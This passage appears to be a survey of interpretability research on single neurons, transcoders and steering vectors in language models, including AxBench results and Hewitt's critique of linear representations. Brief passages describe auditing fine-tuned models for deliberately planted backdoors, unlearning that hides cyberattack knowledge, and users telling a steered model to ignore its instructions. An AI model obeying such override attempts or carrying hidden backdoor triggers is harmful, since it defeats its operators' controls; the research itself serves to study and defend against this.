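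The Texas circuit looks tidier than it is because the researchers left out 12 other neurons by hand and chose a separate multiplier for each group. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of a "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". Even for verb agreement, a circuit needed about 100,000 links between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

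### Transcoder features that are really neurons

If circuits of neurons and circuits of learned features look alike, the learned features may partly be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked this in 13 open transcoders. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so they first needed a single direction to compare. Let $g$ and $u$ be the dot products of the stream with the gate and up vectors. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to

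$$g\,u = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big]$$

The stream points along the sum of the two input vectors when the activation is strongly positive, and along their difference when it is strongly negative. The researchers treated each sign as a separate unit with its own input direction.

Researchers called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest, but they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations, respectively. They were also the most reproducible features. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different random starting values, in most set-ups most of the features found in both were neuron features. A dictionary with a million entries had only about 22,000 shared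 features, roughly the number of neurons in the layer, counting each neuron once for each sign.

Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons. In a causal test, removing the features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Neurons did much worse with phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. This fits the older finding that Pythia needs several neurons to recognise "social security". Neuron features were also rare in the early layers, where models join word pieces. Single neurons are therefore a poor unit for the first kind of combining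 a model does, but a better one for later steps such as naming a capital. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure that the model itself represents every phrase for which a transcoder has a feature.

### How many neurons matter at once

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model whose routers send each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

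The 7.8% figure omits the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. The ablation did not touch this shared expert. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

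The same post repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. So the neurons are sparse in that most can be dropped for any given token, but far more remain than anyone could read through.

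Average loss may also understate how much weak activations matter, because a computation that the model rarely needs could depend on them and hardly affect the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly objects that the choice of prompts determines how interpretable a model looks. Researchers want to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, and ordinary text contains few such situations.

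### Predicting when a neuron is active

Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, rather than mainly by the texts that activate it. They then group the cases into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effect far outweighed the others.

AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only this description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would probably still separate its passages from random ones. Only a test that included passages about places like Utah or Wyoming would show that the description is too broad.

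In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description, and these predictions replaced the neuron's real activations. This simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence that the descriptions are right, but the simulation covers only strong activations.

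One reason to focus on strong activations is that Tigges and colleagues found neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But this focus also makes neurons look cleaner. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well examples of one neuron could be told apart from examples of others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range.

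Cammarata's essay makes the strongest claim about how often a neuron has a single function. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says these figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one concept. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats.

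Cammarata also argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. He takes such histories as evidence against superposition, because the neuron spread to something related rather than to an arbitrary second concept. But a neuron with an intelligible history can still be ambiguous now, and later layers have to resolve that ambiguity. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead assumes that many neurons have distinct and often unrelated triggers, and splits each neuron's activations into several modes rather than giving them all one description.

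All these studies need good baselines. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons can also look selective because the router sorts the tokens before they reach a neuron. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, but inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

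### One output or several

Shone and Dunlap avoid some of these problems by studying a neuron's output. They apply the J-lens to its output vector to see which words it promotes, then test the result by switching the neuron off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. On this view, the John neuron is not a problem, because its two triggers lead to one output.

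The 1% figure depends on what counts as unrelated and on which concepts the J-lens can identify. A neuron that writes a concept with no token of its own might look like a neuron for a nearby word, or like noise.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, reach a less tidy picture of the same Llama model. They look for several meaningful directions within a single neuron's weights. Starting from a weight vector $w$, they rotate it into a vector $v$ that minimises

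$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(v\,U)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $U$ is the unembedding. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens get extreme scores and most get scores near the average, as one would expect of a vector for a single concept. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original weights. After finding one such direction, which they call a vocabulary channel, they mask its main tokens and search again, 50 times in all.

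One test of the channels for a neuron's gate vector used texts written by a language model, some of which matched a channel's description and some of which didn't. In layer 18 of Llama, the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts for 71% of channels, compared with a random baseline of 25%. Removing one channel from a neuron's output vector could also stop the neuron from promoting a specific concept.

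The masking forces every search to find new words, so 50 channels aren't evidence of 50 concepts. The results are compatible with Shone and Dunlap's if most channels of an output vector are related, or if all but one are usually too weak to matter. But they show that "one neuron, one concept" is at best an approximation, even for the output.

On either account, facts are distributed across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact. Recall may therefore work by adding up several contributions, as the prediction of "her" after "princess" does, and switching off one well-labelled neuron is unlikely to delete a fact.

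### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

The remaining objection to treating single neurons as the unit of a concept was that layers don't share coordinates. Shone and Dunlap tested this by adding a neuron's output from one layer to another. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, so a direction that stands for "John" in one layer stands for much the same thing in others.

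A shared basis would make composition across layers simpler. An early neuron's output, like a steering vector, shifts the inputs of later neurons, however many layers lie between them. If "Texas" keeps the same direction across layers, a neuron that looks up capitals can read it wherever it was written, and neurons in several layers can add to the same signal. Otherwise, the layers in between would have to keep translating it. A shared basis would also help explain why back-patching works and would support the case for looped transformers, since an early layer can use a vector from a later one only if the two layers represent things in similar ways.

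However, part of this stability follows from the architecture, because the layers share one residual stream. A vector that points at the output word "John" will raise that word's score when written at almost any layer, even if no later layer can use it. For composition, the neurons that matter are those that write an intermediate concept. A useful experiment would move the output of a "Texas" neuron a few layers earlier or later and check whether the model still answers "Austin", not just whether it becomes more likely to say "Texas".

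The basis also seems to be only roughly fixed. The J-lens's separate correction for each layer helps, so directions must drift at least somewhat between layers.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write a different vector to each later layer, which is more freedom than they need if the drift is small. In two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on its outputs to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron. They call this evidence preliminary, but it is consistent with the result from the toy network, where a cross-layer transcoder merged two steps into one.

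### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A neuron that activates in a recognisable context and has a single readable output might be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" whose input weights detect a situation and whose output vector pushes the model in a fixed direction. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts.

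These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE entries had also done worse than trained probes on a similar task. Neurons are therefore most useful when no labelled examples exist yet.

A neuron can detect a concept well without representing it. On the two-word phrases, the best neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but for almost none of them did the example that activated the neuron most contain the phrase. They were probably responding to something that tends to occur with the phrase, so a neuron with a high score can still fail on a different kind of text.

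For steering, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Steering adds the output vector $w$ whether or not the neuron is active, which discards the context gate and tests only what later layers do with $w$. Arora and colleagues instead scaled the "say a capital" neuron's own contribution. If $a$ is the neuron's normal activation and $\alpha$ the multiplier, this changes the stream to

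$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,a\,w$$

Scaling changes nothing where the activation $a$ is zero, so it can't introduce a concept that the neuron has not already detected. But an effect from scaling is better evidence that the model uses the neuron in normal operation.

Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, such as backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had. Shone and Dunlap used the same comparison to test unlearning methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

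## Comparing steering methods, and one vector that steers four tasks

A neuron's output vector is only one source of a steering vector. Researchers who want a model to write more politely or refuse more often usually start from examples of the behaviour and calculate a vector from them. Until 2025, most steering methods had been tested on only a few behaviours. That year, a benchmark called AxBench compared a dozen of them on hundreds of concepts. On average, asking the model to include the concept worked better than any of these methods.

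### From examples to a vector

Steering of this kind dates from 2023. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) credits the idea to Turner and colleagues and two other groups. *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors* describes the simplest version, in which adding the vector for the token "wedding" to one layer makes a model more likely to mention weddings. But a single word's vector also includes everything else the model represents about that word.

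Averaging over many examples removes some of this. The most established method, according to *Selective Steering* (2026), is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, average the residual stream vectors of each set at one layer, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}}$$

Suppose the stream had only three coordinates, with known meanings:

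| Text | Sentiment | Films | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film review | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Positive café review | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative film review | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Negative café review | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The positive mean is (3, 2, 1), the negative mean is (−2, 2, 0), and the difference is (5, 0, 1). The subject cancels out because both sets cover the same subjects. The 1 remains because the positive reviews happened to be more formal, so this vector would make the model's writing slightly more formal as well as more positive. In a real model the coordinates have no labels, so nobody would notice that the vector includes formality.

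A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides ready-made directions, but someone has to choose the right entry from a dictionary of thousands or millions.

The remaining option is to train the vector. Researchers add it to the stream, keep the model's weights fixed, and use gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model assigns more probability to the responses they want. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a version called BiPO, which learns from pairs of responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Adding the vector should favour the first response, and subtracting it should favour the second. Its developers used training because they found that vectors calculated from differences in activations did not always match the behaviour they wanted.

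### Where to add it, and how strongly

Researchers usually add the vector near the middle of the model. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used layer 32 of a 64-layer Qwen model because earlier studies had found that half depth usually works best. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason: a vector added halfway still has half the network ahead to act on it. Adding it much earlier is a problem because the model may not yet represent the text in terms of the concept.

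The rule is rough. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering sentiment was between 15 and 21 in all three models tested, but the best layer for refusal was 20 in Qwen and 8 in Mistral. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to redirect completions from one entity to another in two small models. Steering at the middle layer had no effect in either model, but it worked at a layer Billa had picked by applying the unembedding to each layer and measuring how accessible the concept was. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, the peak of this measure correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91.

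Another way to choose a layer is to check whether different examples give similar steering directions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) calculated 500 difference vectors for each concept at each layer, and found that steering tended to work best at layers where these vectors pointed in similar directions. The best layers varied so much between concepts that a test at one fixed layer could make steering look unreliable when it would have worked at another. A concept may also have no single best layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured seven concepts in 35 models and found that a concept often becomes distinguishable in several separate stretches of layers. He had predicted that intervening in the middle of such a stretch would work best, but the data didn't support this.

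In the AxBench experiments, stronger steering always made models worse at following the user's instruction. In later layers, it also kept making the concept more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept became more prominent up to a point and then less so. Researchers therefore try a range of strengths and keep the one with the best overall result.

The strength can also vary with the text. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model by writing a program that edited its weights, which commentators took as a sign that models could reason directly about weights. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. In simplified form, if $x$ is the current activation vector, the edit changes the stream to

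$$h' = h + (s\cdot x)\,v$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction related to repetitive loops in the model's output and $s\cdot x$ sets how strongly to push. Astra calculated $v$ from short artificial examples with and without repetition, which worked better than using the model's real answers. Training $s$ improved the results further.

### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answer to an unrelated request. The 500 concepts come from the labels of SAE entries for Google's Gemma 2 models, and each has 144 training examples. The test uses ten everyday instructions per concept, five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and five to determine the score.

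A language model judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present ($c$), whether the answer follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer that ignores the instruction scores 0 overall, even if it discusses the concept fluently. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.2. Golden Gate Claude would probably have lost marks on instruction-following.

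The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages across both models and their layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B only) | | 0.676 |
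| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Prompting worked much better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while most of the vectors worked little or no better on the larger model.

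The methods rank differently in the two columns. A linear probe is among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE entries by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Probes can pick up differences that later layers don't use, so the direction that best detects a concept may work poorly for making the model express it.

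AxBench puts some methods at a disadvantage. Its developers acknowledge that the SAEs scored low partly because the automated labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are fine-grained and that its instructions were not designed to test them. Using fixed layers may also have hurt methods that depend on finding the right layer.

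### Choosing SAE entries by what they do

Researchers usually choose an SAE entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this often selects the wrong entries, because many entries mainly detect something in the input and have little influence on the output.

One entry in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". When the researchers increased it moderately on the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher, which they counted as no steering effect. When they increased it a lot, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An entry in layer 22 whose direction promotes "hair" was not active on that word in the sampled texts. When they increased it, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

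To find entries of the second kind, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to an entry's direction to see which tokens it should promote. They then strongly increase the entry on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely those tokens become. Entries in the first half of the layers usually scored near zero on this output test, and those in the last third scored much higher. Entries in between tended to score low both as detectors and as promoters of their own tokens, and they may include intermediate concepts. The test finds good steering vectors but could miss the entries that matter most for composition, because an entry that matters only when the model is answering a particular question would do badly on a neutral prompt.

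On AxBench, keeping only SAE entries with high output scores raised the SAE score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against the scores AxBench reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher, so part of that improvement came from other differences in the set-up. Because each concept comes from an SAE entry, filtering also removes concepts, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500.

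A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) labelled SAE entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each site, they kept the 50 best matches between an entry and a tag and chose a separate strength for each. On several sites, steering did about as well as LoRA had done on AxBench. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and it still did better than steering. Removing the output test made little difference, which suggests that a good label matters more than Arad and colleagues' results implied. But the 50 best matches on familiar topics are an easier test than AxBench's concepts, so the comparison with LoRA favours steering.

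*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the entries most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. Some entries that the usual ranking missed worked about as well, if their directions were close to the direction of a probe for the behaviour. We would expect this if the SAE had split one concept among several entries.

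### Training better vectors

A single trained vector can do much better than AxBench suggested. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a training method called RePS. For each instruction $x$, it uses an ordinary response $y$ and a response $y_c$ that includes the concept. If $p_+$ is the model's probability with the vector added, training increases

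$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p_+(y_c \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_+(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_c|$ and $|y|$ stops long responses from counting more than short ones. The factor $\beta$ is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the concept response. A matching term handles the reverse case, where the researchers remove the vector's direction from the stream and train the model to prefer the ordinary response.

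BiPO makes a similar comparison but measures each probability relative to the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to its normal behaviour. Wu and colleagues think this is why BiPO fails at drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The table compares methods that add one vector and includes prompting for reference. The scores for Gemma 3 27B cover 100 concepts.

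| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.547 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.269 |
| Training on concept responses only | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.228 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | |
| SAE entry | 0.177 | 0.191 | |

Training does not guarantee a good vector. BiPO did worse than the difference of means here, and in AxBench a vector trained only on concept responses came last of all the methods, averaging 0.026. Wu and colleagues got 0.650 from the same kind of objective on the same models and layers. They searched widely for good settings and varied the steering strength during training, which they say made training much more stable. A low score for a steering method can therefore reflect how carefully someone tuned it.

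Vectors have a clearer advantage when a user tries to undo the steering. Wu and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B avoid certain kinds of output, either with a written instruction or by steering against the trained vector. They then had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. Steering scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. Larger models were easier to attack this way because they follow the attacker's instructions better too.

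By May 2026, steering had overtaken prompting on part of AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained an intervention to reproduce the changes a prompt makes to a model's activations. The intervention beat prompting on both Gemma 2 models at layer 20 by making the concept more prominent, although the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

### Adding several vectors

If concepts are directions that add up, a researcher should be able to make a model both formal and cheerful by adding two vectors. One obstacle is that vectors for different traits have very different lengths, and which vector is longest changes from layer to layer (*ORBIT*, 2026). If two perpendicular vectors have lengths 10 and 2, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the first and only 0.20 with the second, so it mostly steers the model toward the first trait.

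Rescaling the vectors solves this problem, but others remain. *SYNC* (2026) reviews earlier attempts and describes interference between vectors and mixed results from adding or averaging them. Adding two BiPO vectors did preserve both behaviours, and sometimes strengthened them, but the test covered only pairs.

If steering fails to combine two traits, that is weak evidence against the idea that concepts combine by addition, because prompting has similar trouble. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Fritz, 2026) reports that models often lose control of a trait such as humour or persuasiveness when a prompt asks for two at once. The combination may be hard for the model whether it is steered or prompted.

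### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, published a more direct challenge in November 2026. He trained a single vector $v$ by gradient descent so that it steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. One task is to write with negative sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. With four strengths $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$,

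$$h + \alpha_k v \;\longrightarrow\; \text{task } k \text{ only}$$

In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model well towards its own task. When he added them together, the model did an unrelated third task.

Hewitt uses these results to question two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector along a concept's direction represents more of the concept, or more confidence in it. A text that is probably about Monday should produce a shorter Monday vector than one that is certainly about Monday. "Composition as addition" means that a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, so it represents feedback in an informal style as the sum of the vectors for feedback and informal style. If both ideas held for every steering vector, a longer $v$ would produce more of the same task, and the sum of two vectors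 would produce both tasks.

Biases and nonlinearities make it easy to see how both results are possible. Suppose three neurons read the same direction with different biases, and write to the stream in the proportions 1, −2 and 1. At steering strength $\alpha$, their combined output is

$$r(\alpha) = \max(0,\alpha-1) - 2\max(0,\alpha-2) + \max(0,\alpha-3)$$

This is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 onwards. Another group of neurons with larger biases could respond only to strengths between 5 and 7 and promote something else. If four such groups happened to respond to the same direction, it would steer towards four tasks, depending on its strength.

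The second result needs a neuron that responds only to two inputs together, like the earlier example with a bias of −1.5. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ each supply one of the inputs, only their sum activates the neuron, which can then promote a third task. Other neurons would have to suppress the first two tasks. These toy examples don't show what happened in Hewitt's models. But a neuron that turns "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin" works the same way, so a model that combines concepts must sometimes respond to a sum with an output that neither part would produce alone.

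Olah's ideas are about how a model represents its own concepts, whereas Hewitt tested how it responds to vectors that he constructed. A model could store "Texas" and "capital" as two directions, add them in the residual stream, and still respond nonlinearly to their sum, so the experiments don't show that models store concepts differently. They do rule out the common assumption that any direction that steers a model is a concept that can be strengthened, weakened, and added to others. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but argues that researchers should test this before relying on it.

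### Whether a trained vector is natural

One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so the search may have found directions that the model never uses. A difference of means or an SAE entry at least comes from the model's own activations.

Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. An average of many activations is odd too, because the model may never produce anything like it on real text. Trained vectors also steer better and degrade the output less. He invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

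The point about averages is fair, but the point about performance is weaker, even setting aside BiPO's poor results. A vector can be excellent at producing a behaviour without matching the concept the model normally uses to produce it. AxBench's probes showed a similar gap, in that a vector can detect a concept well without steering well.

One possible definition is that a vector is natural at strength $\alpha$ if ordinary texts also move the stream about that far along it. A difference of means has some claim to this at a strength of 1, since

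$$\mu_{\text{neg}} + d = \mu_{\text{pos}}$$

so adding it moves the average of one set of real texts exactly onto the average of the other. It loses that claim at a strength of 10, as does the Golden Gate Bridge entry when researchers fix it at ten times its highest observed value. Measuring how far ordinary text moves the stream along Hewitt's $v$ would show whether the model ever reaches any of his four strengths unaided. If it reaches only one, the other three tasks reveal little about normal operation. If it reaches all four, "intensity as scaling" fails for a direction that the model uses.

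The J-lens swaps are less prone to this problem because they add the new concept at the same strength the old one had. But Hewitt's result shows that doubling the strength of a vector that works is risky, since its effect at one strength doesn't predict its effect at another.

### Behaviour, concepts and side effects

A successful steering experiment can support three claims: that the vector changes the model's behaviour, that it represents a concept the model already has, and that the change is limited to that concept. The evidence for Hewitt's vector clearly supports only the claim that it changes behaviour.

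Showing that a steering vector changes behaviour requires testing it on new prompts, scoring the behaviour and comparing the vector with others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of control vector. The first is an unrelated vector of the same length. The second is a difference of means calculated after shuffling the labels on the examples, so that it is unrelated to the behaviour. The third disturbs unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does, which tests whether any equally large disturbance would change the behaviour.

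Showing that the vector represents a concept the model itself uses requires more evidence. The direction should be active when ordinary text involves the concept, removing it should impair tasks that need the concept, and changing it by a normal amount should change what the model infers from the concept. Swapping Texas for California partly met the last condition, because the model answered "Sacramento" and not just "California", but the features needed unusual strengths.

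Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this claim by splitting steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE entries for Gemma 2 2B. If a concept's vector contains the model's representation of it, the matching SAE entry should be among the largest parts. It was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than chance. This is a reason not to infer a concept from a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the vectors miss the model's concepts. The mismatch could instead come from the SAE entries, which have unreliable labels and split or absorb one another's concepts.

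A single word can also correspond to more than one direction inside a model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models as the models either answered questionnaires about taking risks or made risky choices in a task. They compared nine ways of extracting a vector and found that the directions that changed what the models reported were largely separate from those that changed what the models did. A "risk-taking" vector that makes a model sound more cautious on a questionnaire therefore might not make it more cautious in practice.

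The claim that steering changes only one concept fails most often. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the others. Steering a behaviour significantly affected 33% to 50% of the others on average, or about 22 to 33 behaviours. In Gemma 3 4B, a vector for taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while one for detecting harmful intent affected 9. Random directions had almost no effect, so the side effects came from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the model in general.

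Some of these effects may be part of the concept. A model that takes more initiative should probably also offer more suggestions, so a good initiative vector would change both. To separate expected effects from unwanted ones, researchers would have to say in advance which behaviours should change.

Loss of ability is easier to recognise as damage. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering tends to make models perform worse, often much worse, and that many studies don't measure this or use measures that understate it. It recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well they still predict high-quality text. Jørgensen and Hansen, who set out to defend SAEs as a steering method, call steering with them "controlled damage".
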